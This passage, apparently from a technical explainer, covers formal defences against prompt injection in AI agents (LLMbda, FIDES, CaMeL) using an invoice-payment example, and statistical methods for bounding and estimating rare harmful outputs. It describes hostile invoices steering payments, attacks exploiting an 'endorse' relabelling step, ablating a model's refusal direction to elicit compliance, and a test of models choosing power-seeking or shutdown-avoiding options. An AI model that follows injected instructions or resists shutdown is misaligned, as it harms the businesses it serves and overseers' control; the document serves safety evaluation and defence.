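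Ideally, two starting points that differ only in untrusted data would give the same distribution of trusted results. This can fail if the untrusted data affects whether the program finishes, so the theorem has a weaker condition. Let μ and ν be the two distributions of trusted results. They are *compatible* if there is a third distribution ω, also with total at most 1, such that for every result q

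μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q).

Intuitively, one could make μ and ν equal by letting more of the unfinished runs finish.

For example, suppose a program asks the model whether to pay bills today or on Friday. The conversation contains only the company's instructions, and the program reads the invoice separately. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Trusted result | Honest invoice (μ) | Hostile invoice (ν) | Larger of the two |
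|---|---|---|---|
| Pay today | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pay on Friday | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No result | 0.10 | 0.10 | |

The larger values add up to 1.00, so they can serve as ω and the distributions are compatible. If the hostile invoice had changed the split to 0.20 and 0.70, the larger values would add up to 1.30 and the distributions would be incompatible. By the theorem, no LLMbda program without an explicit relabelling step can behave this way, whichever model it calls.

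### How much can leak

Garby and colleagues also bound the difference between the two distributions. Write div(μ) for the probability that μ gives no result, and measure the difference by Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|. For compatible distributions,

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

The bound follows from the identity |x − y| = 2 max(x, y) − x − y, which makes Δ the sum of the larger values minus half the combined totals of μ and ν. The sum of the larger values is at most 1, and the two totals are 1 − div(μ) and 1 − div(ν), so Δ ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν))/2. In the table, both sides equal 0.10. If the program always finishes, the bound is 0 and the distributions are identical.

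Compatibility also has a one-sided consequence that is easier to use. For any set A of trusted results,

ν(A) ≤ μ(A) + div(μ).

If runs with legitimate invoices produce a result 98% of the time, a malicious invoice cannot raise the chance of any trusted outcome by more than 2 percentage points, but it can lower that chance to zero by making every run stop.

These bounds apply to one run, and a program that retries can leak more. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, an earlier defence that also tracks labels. CaMeL's retry loop is ordinary Python code outside its label tracking. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could leak the whole secret one bit at a time. In their own agent, the retry loop is an LLMbda program that runs on simulated data before acting on the real data.

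### A theorem about probabilities that holds for every model

The LLMbda theorem is a worst-case guarantee, even though it is stated in terms of probabilities. It compares two distributions that come from the same model, and it holds for every probability function one could put in the model's place, so nobody has to measure the probabilities. A new model would change the numbers in both columns of the table, but the columns would still be compatible. A measured wrong-payee rate, by contrast, applies only to the model it was measured on.

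The guarantee for trusted results applies only to programs that never relabel untrusted data as trusted. This is a serious restriction for the invoice agent, because the payee and the amount come from the invoice and are therefore untrusted. A payment tool that required trusted values would refuse every payment. LLMbda has an `endorse` instruction that relabels such data as trusted, but programs that use it keep only the guarantee that secrets don't leak into public results. In the benchmark tests, the only two attacks that succeeded relied on `endorse`. The user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

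A program can limit the damage by accepting only a choice from a short list, such as the approved payees, but a hostile invoice could still lead the model to choose Hartley Services from that list.

### The narrower guarantee of FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which also tracks labels. Its formal guarantee covers an agent loop with a fixed structure, in which the scaffold gets an action from the model, checks the labels against a policy, performs the tool call and repeats. The tools and the policy can vary, but the LLMbda theorem is broader because it also covers agents that write and run their own programs.

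Costa and colleagues use explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference, in their FIDES result, although Garby and colleagues describe it as a noninterference theorem. Each path through the loop is a particular series of steps that changes the stored data by some function g. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every path, if two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂ have the same public part, then so do g(d₁) and g(d₂). The condition does not restrict which path the agent takes.

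For example, suppose the agent pays Hartley Supplies early if the company's secret bank balance is above £50,000. Each execution path has the same public effect whatever the balance, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. Hartley Supplies can still infer that the balance is high when the money arrives early. In LLMbda, the decision to pay would carry a secret label, and a payment tool that checked for that label would refuse the payment.

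Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because, they argue, full noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read a secret, making many useful agents impossible.

They also assume that the model is deterministic, which real models generally are not. This is probably a minor restriction, since one could fix the random draws in advance and apply the argument to each set of draws. The LLMbda theorem does not need this step because it handles the model's randomness directly.

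### Stronger claims and the models that break them

The strongest thing a worst-case proof can establish for all models is that the trace lies in A, the set of all traces that the scaffold allows for some sequence of model outputs. For any trace in A, some model produces it, namely a program that prints those outputs in order. A claim that rules out even one trace in A is therefore false for some model.

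A model that may output anything may never request a payment, so no proof can show that the agent finishes its work. The LLMbda theorem doesn't guarantee completion either. A program that never returns a result satisfies it trivially, because its output distribution has total probability 0, and such a distribution is compatible with every other.

Ciliberto and colleagues say that their theorem does not guarantee that a pending request ever runs. Requiring a proof for each call can make it harder for the agent to finish, because no general procedure can decide every such statement and the agent may not find a proof in time. They leave open how often this would happen in practice. They can guarantee a deadline, because the Airlock can end the contract and refund the client by itself, much as the timer puts unpaid invoices in a person's queue at 5 p.m.

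The model that always names Hartley Services also rules out any proof that a permitted payment is the right one. If it requests £100 in every run, the first 20 runs use up the daily cap and the scaffold refuses the other 180 requests, so the company's real suppliers go unpaid.

The same problem arises in contracts that people write carefully. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still deliver a trip that nobody can take. Better clauses would fix this case, but the parties have to notice the omission first.

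Proofs cannot establish that a model's judgement is correct. Some clauses need a judgement that no formula captures, such as whether a hotel suits a family. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties agree on an "expert", such as a language model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as true. In their example, the agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock records each rating, so an agent that gets a 5 can't keep asking until it gets an 8. The theorem then guarantees that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7. But this guarantee would hold even if the expert rated every hotel 10, and a hotel could write its description to get a high rating.

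A company can shrink A by adding checks, and each check makes a stronger claim provable. But to check that a payment goes to the right supplier, the scaffold would have to be able to identify that supplier itself, and the company would no longer need the model to choose the payee.

### What the proofs take for granted

Worst-case proofs assume nothing about how the model behaves, but they assume a lot about the system around it. The proof checker must be sound, and the deployed software must match the software in the theorem. LLMbda's theorems, for example, cover its interpreter but not the code that sends prompts over the network. The bank and other services must behave as their descriptions allow, and the agent must have no way to act except through the scaffold. Developers must label data correctly at its source and put a check on every sensitive tool. LLMbda also assumes that the model's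 reply depends only on the conversation it receives. A model that remembered earlier conversations could carry text from a hostile invoice into a conversation that the program treats as trusted. The provider sees everything in the prompt, so a proof that secrets stay inside the company has to count the provider as a permitted reader. Costa and colleagues leave out side channels such as timing and the length of network messages, which might reveal a secret even if every labelled value is safe.

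## How many test runs does it take to bound a rare harmful action?

No proof can rule out the payment to Hartley Services, so the invoice company has to run the agent on invoices whose true payee it knows and count the wrong payments. If it finds none in n runs, the true rate of wrong payments could still be above zero, and the company wants to know how high it could be.

### When no run goes wrong

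Let p be the chance that one run ends in a wrong payment. If the runs are independent and p is the same in each, the chance that all n go right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This chance falls as p rises. At some value of p it equals 5%, and for any larger p a clean test would be less than a 1-in-20 event. That value is the 95% upper confidence bound:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, U is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. This is called the rule of three. For U to be at most 1 in 1,000, 0.999ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least 2,995. The invoice agent handles that many invoices in 15 days. Even if a test of this size finds no wrong payments, the company can't rule out one every five days. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the test needs about 4,600 runs.

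The price of a test run varies widely with the agent. In *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents after each change, Bhardwaj (2026) ran 7,605 trials for $227, or about three cents each, but estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. At those prices, 2,995 runs would cost about $90 at the low end and $15,000 to $45,000 for complex runs on a leading model.

The bound also holds only if the testers notice every failure, one of the conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. If the company's checkers miss one wrong payment in ten, it needs about 3,330 clean runs to bound the true rate at 1 in 1,000.

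### After one or two failures

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. If a test shows k failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer is exactly 5%. For one failure it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

When p is small, the left side depends almost entirely on λ = np and is close to e^(−λ)(1 + λ). Setting this to 0.05 gives λ = 4.74. For two failures, the equation is e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.05, which gives λ = 6.30.

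| Wrong payments seen | 95% upper bound | Bound after 3,000 runs | Runs to get below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% | 6,294 |

A good agent can fail a test that tolerates no failures. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the target rate, has a 26% chance of making at least one wrong payment in 2,995 runs. A company that expects its agent to be good but imperfect might therefore plan the longer test and allow two failures.

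The Clopper-Pearson method also gives a lower bound, which is zero whenever the test is clean, because a clean test of any size is compatible with a harm that never happens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a main limitation for harmful outputs, since getting a positive lower bound takes a very large number of samples when harm is rare.

### From the test to a million runs

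A low rate per run can still mean near-certain harm over a long deployment. The chance of at least one harmful action in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below 5% over a million runs, p must be at most

1 − 0.95^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁸,

or about one in 19.5 million. By the rule of three, a clean test has to include about 3.0/(5.1 × 10⁻⁸), or 58 million runs, to show this.

One of the 5% figures is the chance of harm that the company accepts in deployment, and the other is the chance that a bad agent passes the test. Together they require about 58 clean test runs (ln 0.05/ln 0.95) for every run in deployment, whatever the size of the deployment. The invoice agent makes 73,000 runs a year, so covering one year takes 4.3 million clean runs.

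This standard suits a harm that must not happen even once. A company that could tolerate ten wrong payments in a million runs needs p = 1 in 100,000, and 300,000 clean runs would be enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a much larger deployment, with a billion users running agents continuously, in which a one-in-a-billion failure would happen many times. Its method is one of several that make rare outputs more common and then correct for the change, so that fewer runs are needed.

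### What a clean benchmark can certify

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites for language models, most of them collections of harmful requests. Its central quantity is false certification, the probability that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful output in the whole test. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, this probability is 73.1% for StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59.4% for AdvBench, which has 520. The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 needed to bound that rate at 95% confidence.

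Chance that a test shows no harm at all, by true rate and number of prompts:

| True harm rate | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Most existing suites are large enough to test for common harms. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that laboratories publish the upper bound on the harm rate instead of reporting that they saw no harmful outputs. If a run of AdvBench produces no harmful outputs, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174.

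The 73.1% is easy to misread. It does not mean that a model with a clean result has a 73.1% chance of being unsafe, which also depends on how likely the model was to be unsafe beforehand. Kaur handles this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two harm rates predict the result. For a clean test of n prompts and rates of p and p/2, the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and p = 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77. After a clean result, someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower their probability for the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. Cutting the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100 takes 915 clean prompts at p = 1 in 100 and 9,204 at p = 1 in 1,000. That factor suits a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

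Kaur concludes that beyond some point larger benchmarks are the wrong tool. Suppose a laboratory can run at most 100,000 prompts. For any harm rate p below about 1.4 in 100,000, seeing no harm in all of those runs cuts the odds that the rate is p rather than p/2 by less than half. Comparing p with zero instead only halves the threshold, to about 0.7 in 100,000.

A stronger objection is that testers can attack a model instead of sampling passively. Suppose a skilled attacker gets harmful behavior from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt by that attacker gives about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts at 1 in 1,000. If the attacker also succeeded against 90% of safe models, a failed attempt would give no evidence either way. Someone therefore has to measure both rates, for example by attacking a model known to have the dangerous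 capability, and laboratories almost never report them.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers ran into the same problem decades earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure. For the civil aircraft standard of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

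Reliability growth models, which predict the final version's failure rate by extrapolating the improvement as testers find and fix bugs, can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. On that trend, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

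Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that, even for modest targets, earlier test results cannot show whether the last fix introduced a new fault. The conservative policy is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the clean runs since the repair. For the invoice agent, editing the prompt after run 2,900 resets the count to zero.

People also hoped to reach very low failure rates through redundancy. If three separately written programs fail independently, each on one input in a million, a majority vote fails on about three in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independent failures would produce. The company would also be wrong to assume independence by multiplying the invoice agent's error rate by that of a second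 model reviewing the payments, because both models could confuse Hartley Supplies with Hartley Services.

Agents can be tested faster than flight computers. Butler and Finelli note that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.1 million years shrink to 1.3. Agents are also easy to copy, so many tests can run at once. With 10,000 copies and one minute per run (illustrative figures), 58 million runs take four days. But each run needs a fresh invoice with a known payee, and at 200 a day the company would take 800 years to receive that many. It would have to invent nearly all of them, so the bound would apply to invented invoices rather than real ones.

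Testing can support more modest targets. Littlewood calculates that 46,000 failure-free demands give 99% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 per demand. Engineers ran a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, after the regulator had licensed the software. Littlewood also distinguishes achieving reliability from showing it in advance. Some civil aircraft turned out to be as safe as their makers had claimed, though no test could have established this before they flew.

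### What prior evidence adds

A Bayesian argument starts from a prior, a probability distribution over p that describes what the company believed before testing. After n clean runs, the company multiplies the prior by (1 − p)ⁿ and rescales. If it considered every value of p equally likely beforehand, the 95% upper bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), so it needs exactly one fewer run than it would without a prior.

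A more favourable prior can reduce the number of runs further. A prior with density proportional to (1 − p)^(b−1) has the same effect as b clean runs. If an earlier version of the agent completed 1,000 clean runs and the company gives them full weight, it needs only 1,995 more for the 1-in-1,000 target. Against a target of 58 million, the same 1,000 runs make almost no difference.

The Bayesian approach can also answer a more direct question: what is the chance that the next m runs are all clean? Starting from the uniform prior, it is

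(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this probability is about one half. Littlewood gives the equivalent result for continuous operation: a system that has worked for t hours has a 50:50 chance of working for another t hours. For a 95% chance of a million clean runs, n has to be about 19 million. This is about a third of the earlier figure of 58 million because this calculation averages over all the rates that remain plausible, while the earlier calculation required the bound itself to meet the deployment target.

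Prior evidence helps much more if it gives substantial probability to p being exactly zero. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that wrong payments are impossible. If the alternative is a rate of 1 in 100, then 3,000 clean runs make it almost certain that p is zero. If the alternative is 1 in 100,000, the same test raises that probability only from 50% to 51%. The conclusion depends mostly on which nonzero rates the company considered.

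A prior of this kind is hard to defend for a language model, which usually gives some probability to every possible token, but it is more plausible for simple code. Littlewood considers a complex safety system with a simple backup that engineers might be able to prove correct. If testing shows that the main system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and experts put the chance that the backup is imperfect at 1 in 100, the combined failure rate is at most 1 in a million. Testing that rate directly would take 4.6 million demands without a failure. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that the main system's chance of failing on a given demand doesn't depend on whether the backup has a flaw. This is easier to believe than the assumption that two programs fail independently, but the 1 in 100 is still a judgement.

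### Stopping early

The 2,995 runs support the bound only if the company chose that number before it started. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the company sees one wrong payment during the planned test. It consults the table above, extends the test to 4,742 runs, sees no more failures and reports a rate below 1 in 1,000. Each entry in the table is correct for a test whose size is fixed in advance. But the company can now pass with either no failures in 2,995 runs or one failure in 4,742, and an agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing.

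Starting again after each failure is worse. If the company allows ten attempts at 2,995 clean runs, the same agent has a 40% chance of passing. Changing the prompt between attempts doesn't remove the problem, because ten different agents, each with a rate of 1 in 1,000, give the same 40% chance that at least one passes. Littlewood's advice to treat a repaired program as new therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts.

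Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a study of what failure-free test records prove, that a rule needs its own calibration if it is chosen after seeing results or may also pass an agent after failures. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) shows how easily this need arises. It uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting agent conversations. For example, it may stop after 150 in a row reach no new decision point, which suggests that fewer than 2% of future conversations will reach one. Because the procedure applies the rule after every conversation, the 95% confidence level is only approximate, as the paper acknowledges.

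One remedy is to decide in advance when to check the results and divide the 5% error allowance among those checks. For example, the company could pass the agent after 3,688 runs with no failures, or after about 5,570 runs with at most one. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 failure rate would pass each check at most 2.5% of the time, so its overall chance of passing is at most 5%.

Another is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after every run, that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. According to *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an ordinary interval offers this protection only at a number of queries fixed beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. It allots an error probability of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to run n, and these add up to δ over all n. The interval after n runs is the observed rate plus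 or minus

√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

The method is valid for any stopping rule, but it is a poor choice for rare harms. With δ = 5% and no failures, the upper end of the interval does not fall below 1 in 1,000 until about 19 million runs. It takes this many runs because the formula allows for as much variation as a fair coin toss, and an event this rare varies far less.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test fits rare harms better. It compares two specific rates as the results come in. For the invoice agent, let R be the probability of the results so far if p is 1 in 10,000, divided by their probability if p is 1 in 1,000. Each clean run multiplies R by about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by 10. The company passes the agent when R reaches 20 and fails it when R drops to 1/20. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average value of R stays at 1, so the chance that R ever reaches 20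 is at most 1 in 20. The company can check R after every run without weakening this guarantee.

An agent with no failures passes the test after 3,327 runs, and each failure adds 2,557 runs to that requirement. The agent fails the test if two failures occur within about the first 1,800 runs. On average, the test takes about 2,500 runs for an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 4,200 for one with a rate of 1 in 10,000. A fixed-length test with comparable error rates for both agents takes 6,294 runs.

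Bhardwaj applies Wald's sequential test to common failures, using it to distinguish a 90% pass rate from 80%. Bhardwaj reports that a fixed test needs 109 runs, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 in both cases, so the sequential test needs about half as many runs as the fixed one.

No stopping rule can meet the 1-in-1,000 target with fewer than 2,995 clean runs. For example, a rule that passes an agent after 2,000 clean runs would pass an agent with a 1-in-1,000 failure rate 13.5% of the time. Early stopping saves runs on bad agents and on good agents that happen to fail.

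### Counting runs or counting steps

An agent run contains many model calls, so a tester could count steps instead of runs. Suppose each invoice takes ten steps. Then 3,000 clean runs contain 30,000 clean steps, and the rule of three bounds the failure rate per step at 1 in 10,000. But a new run also has ten steps, so the bound per run is still 1 in 1,000. Counting steps doesn't tighten the bound, and comparing the rate per step with a target per run is misleading. Butler and Finelli make the conversion for a flight computer that reads its sensors ten times a second, where a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per reading.

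Steps within a run also depend on each other, since the model reads its own earlier output, so a whole run that starts from a fresh prompt is a more natural trial than a single step. Ladkin and Littlewood similarly recommend that, for software with memory, everything the program receives between one reset and the next be treated as a single input. Kaur points out that an expert attacker who sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last, has also carried out only one trial. Whole runs can depend on each other too, which weakens the bound in other ways.

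Published results sometimes mix prompts and responses as units. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot work out how often a user would receive one.

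Counting steps does add evidence when the harm requires several unlikely steps in a row. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse a 2024 evaluation in which testers divided a dangerous task into four milestones and started an agent ten times from a prepared state before each one. The agent failed all forty times. If each milestone has its own success probability, these failures limit the product of the four probabilities to 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000, at 97.5% confidence. Testing the complete task would take about 61,000 runs without a success to establish the same limit.

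This gain assumes that, whatever has happened before, the chance of passing each milestone in real use is no higher than the chance measured from the prepared state. The forty tests do not check this assumption, and it fails if several steps share a cause. Suppose every step succeeds when a hidden condition is present, which happens in 1% of runs, and every step fails when it is absent. Each step then succeeds 1% of the time when tested separately, and so does the whole task, although multiplying the rates for four steps would give one in 100 million.

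The result also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If a failure at any milestone sends the agent back to the start, the forty clean tests bound the chance of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10. Progress could carry over in an invoice fraud. If an attacker gets a supplier's bank details changed and the altered details stay on file, every later run starts with that step already done.

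## Can rare behaviour be estimated from fewer runs?

The figure of 58 million clean runs for a million-run deployment assumes direct sampling, in which a tester runs the agent unchanged and counts the failures. Nearly all of those runs go right, and each one shows only whether the agent failed. But a language model computes a probability for every token it might produce, and many severe failures have milder versions that happen more often. Several methods use this extra information to estimate the rate of a rare failure from a few hundred or a few thousand runs.

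### Sampling from a worse model

Importance sampling draws responses from a *proposal*, a distribution in which the bad behaviour is common, and weights each response to correct for the change. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and q(y) the probability under the proposal. Let h(y) be 1 if the response is bad and 0 otherwise. With k responses y₁, …, yₖ from the proposal, the estimate of the original model's failure rate is

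(1/k) Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] h(yᵢ).

A bad response that the proposal gives a thousand times as often as the original model therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. For the Hartley invoice, suppose there are only three possible responses (the numbers are illustrative):

| Response | Original model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays Hartley Supplies | 0.9999 | 0.50 | not needed |
| Pays Hartley Services | 0.00009 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
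| Writes a note, then pays Hartley Services | 0.00001 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |

A thousand responses from the proposal include about 300 of the second kind and 200 of the third. Their weights sum to 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate, 0.0001. The standard error is about 4% of that rate. Direct sampling would take about 5.7 million responses to reach the same precision.

The tester can compute the weights without knowing the failure rate in advance. Each weight depends only on the probability of one response that has already appeared, which is the product of the response's token probabilities.

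Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built proposals for five open-weight models. They first asked each model 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when the software always picked the most likely token, and 74.0% harmfully at least once when it was sampled randomly 10,000 times per question.

To make such answers common, they used activation steering. They averaged a model's internal activations over a set of unsafe examples and over a set of safe ones, and added a multiple of the difference between the two averages while the model generated text. They then tuned how strongly to steer, how many tokens to generate before switching to the original model, and how much of the original model's token probabilities to blend in.

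With 1,000 responses per question, the estimates mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated an overall saving of 10 to 20 times. This is much smaller than in the Hartley example because real responses are long and their weights vary much more.

The comparison leaves out every question for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. It therefore cannot show how accurate the method is on the rarest behaviour, where a tester would need it most. Some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², too low to check with any feasible amount of direct sampling.

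### Failures that the proposal misses

Importance sampling is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average over many repetitions of the test, but a single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose the original model also gets the payee wrong by copying the name from an older invoice in its prompt. It does this with probability 0.0009, but the proposal does it only once in a million responses. The true failure rate is now 0.001.

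A test of 1,000 proposal responses has a 99.9% chance of containing no such copying error. The estimate then stays near 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate, with no sign in the data that anything is missing. In the other 0.1% of tests, one response with a weight of 900 raises the estimate to about 0.9. The estimate is correct on average over all tests, but in almost every test it is much too low.

Blending in the original model's token probabilities guarantees that the proposal can produce every response the original can, although it may produce some very rarely. A tester who wanted an upper bound could also draw one response in ten directly from the original model. Only those draws would bound the rate of failures that the proposal misses, though, and the rule of three still applies to them.

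The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its model from a provider can't use it without the provider's help. It estimates how often the judge flags responses, which may differ from how often they are harmful. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges and list the judges' mistakes as a source of error. The correct-payee clause avoids this problem because ordinary code can check it by comparing two names.

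For an agent, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its model calls. Angell and colleagues gave this formula for conversations but did not test it. The environment's probabilities cancel because the proposal changes only the model, so a tester doesn't need to know how often the bank's server times out. But the product can vary enormously. Suppose each step's weight is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average weight of a whole run is then 1, but estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about 830 ten-step runs or about 7 million fifty-step runs. Steering only the step that chooses the payee would avoid most of this growth in the number of runs.

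### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Researchers first tested importance sampling for rare model outputs on the simpler problem of estimating how likely a particular token is to be a small model's top choice when inputs come from a formally specified distribution. Pernice and Aranguri report in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that importance sampling did best in that work, and they propose an alternative that does not require weighting the responses.

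Pernice and Aranguri started with two versions of Qwen 3 4B, the original and a copy with the internal direction associated with refusing requests removed. At each token, they mixed the two models' raw scores in proportions set by a number α, where α = 0 gives the altered copy and α = 1 the original. They then measured how often the mixture complied with a harmful request at several values of α. Where the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α increased, so they fitted a line and extended it to α = 1. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, for example, the line would give 0.01% for the original model.

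They tested this on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to distinguish requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. Their method did this as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling.

This test measures whether the method ranks requests correctly. A method could rank every request perfectly and still estimate rates ten times too low, so the 30-fold saving applies to finding risky requests but not necessarily to estimating their rates.

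The straight line is also an empirical pattern, as Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge, and it could fail without warning. Suppose that in the example above a second cause of failure adds 0.1 percentage points at every value of α. The measured rates become 10.1% and 1.1%, and the line now gives about 0.013% for the original model. The true rate is 0.11%, about eight times higher.

The approach is attractive for agents because it avoids a product of weights that can grow out of control. A tester could run a whole agent at each value of α, record whether the run failed, and extrapolate the line. Pernice and Aranguri say that the method extends to multi-turn settings, but they report no experiment that tests this.

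### Forecasting the worst query

Importance sampling and the α method both estimate a failure rate for one fixed prompt, but a small change of wording can affect the outcome more than randomness in the model's sampling. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each question. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a rewording that kept the meaning raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. A tester therefore also has to estimate the failure rate of the worst query in a large deployment.

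Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, answer this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For each test query they compute its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−c),

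with positive constants C and c. They estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, one in 10,000 will exceed 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will exceed about 0.1. A tester who sent 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failure, but a much larger deployment would include queries that cause a failure about one time in ten.

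The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. The absolute errors were small, averaging below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecast fell below the true value 34% of the time, so a developer can't treat it as an upper bound.

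Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model. The probability of any harmful answer is what matters in use, but estimating it takes repeated sampling. In a smaller test of that kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, when the worst query would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

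Another experiment tested choices between actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, and some options would have increased its power or kept it from being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average. That is a good result, but the model only picked answers and did not act on them.

The invoice company could estimate a wrong-payee probability for each of 1,000 invoices and forecast the highest among the 73,000 it handles in a year. That extrapolation is within the range Jones and colleagues tested. But if only a few of its suppliers have near-identical names and none of them appears among the 1,000 invoices, the ten highest probabilities will come from ordinary invoices, and a curve fitted to them can't predict the Hartley problem. The method also assumes that later queries come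 from the same distribution as the test set.

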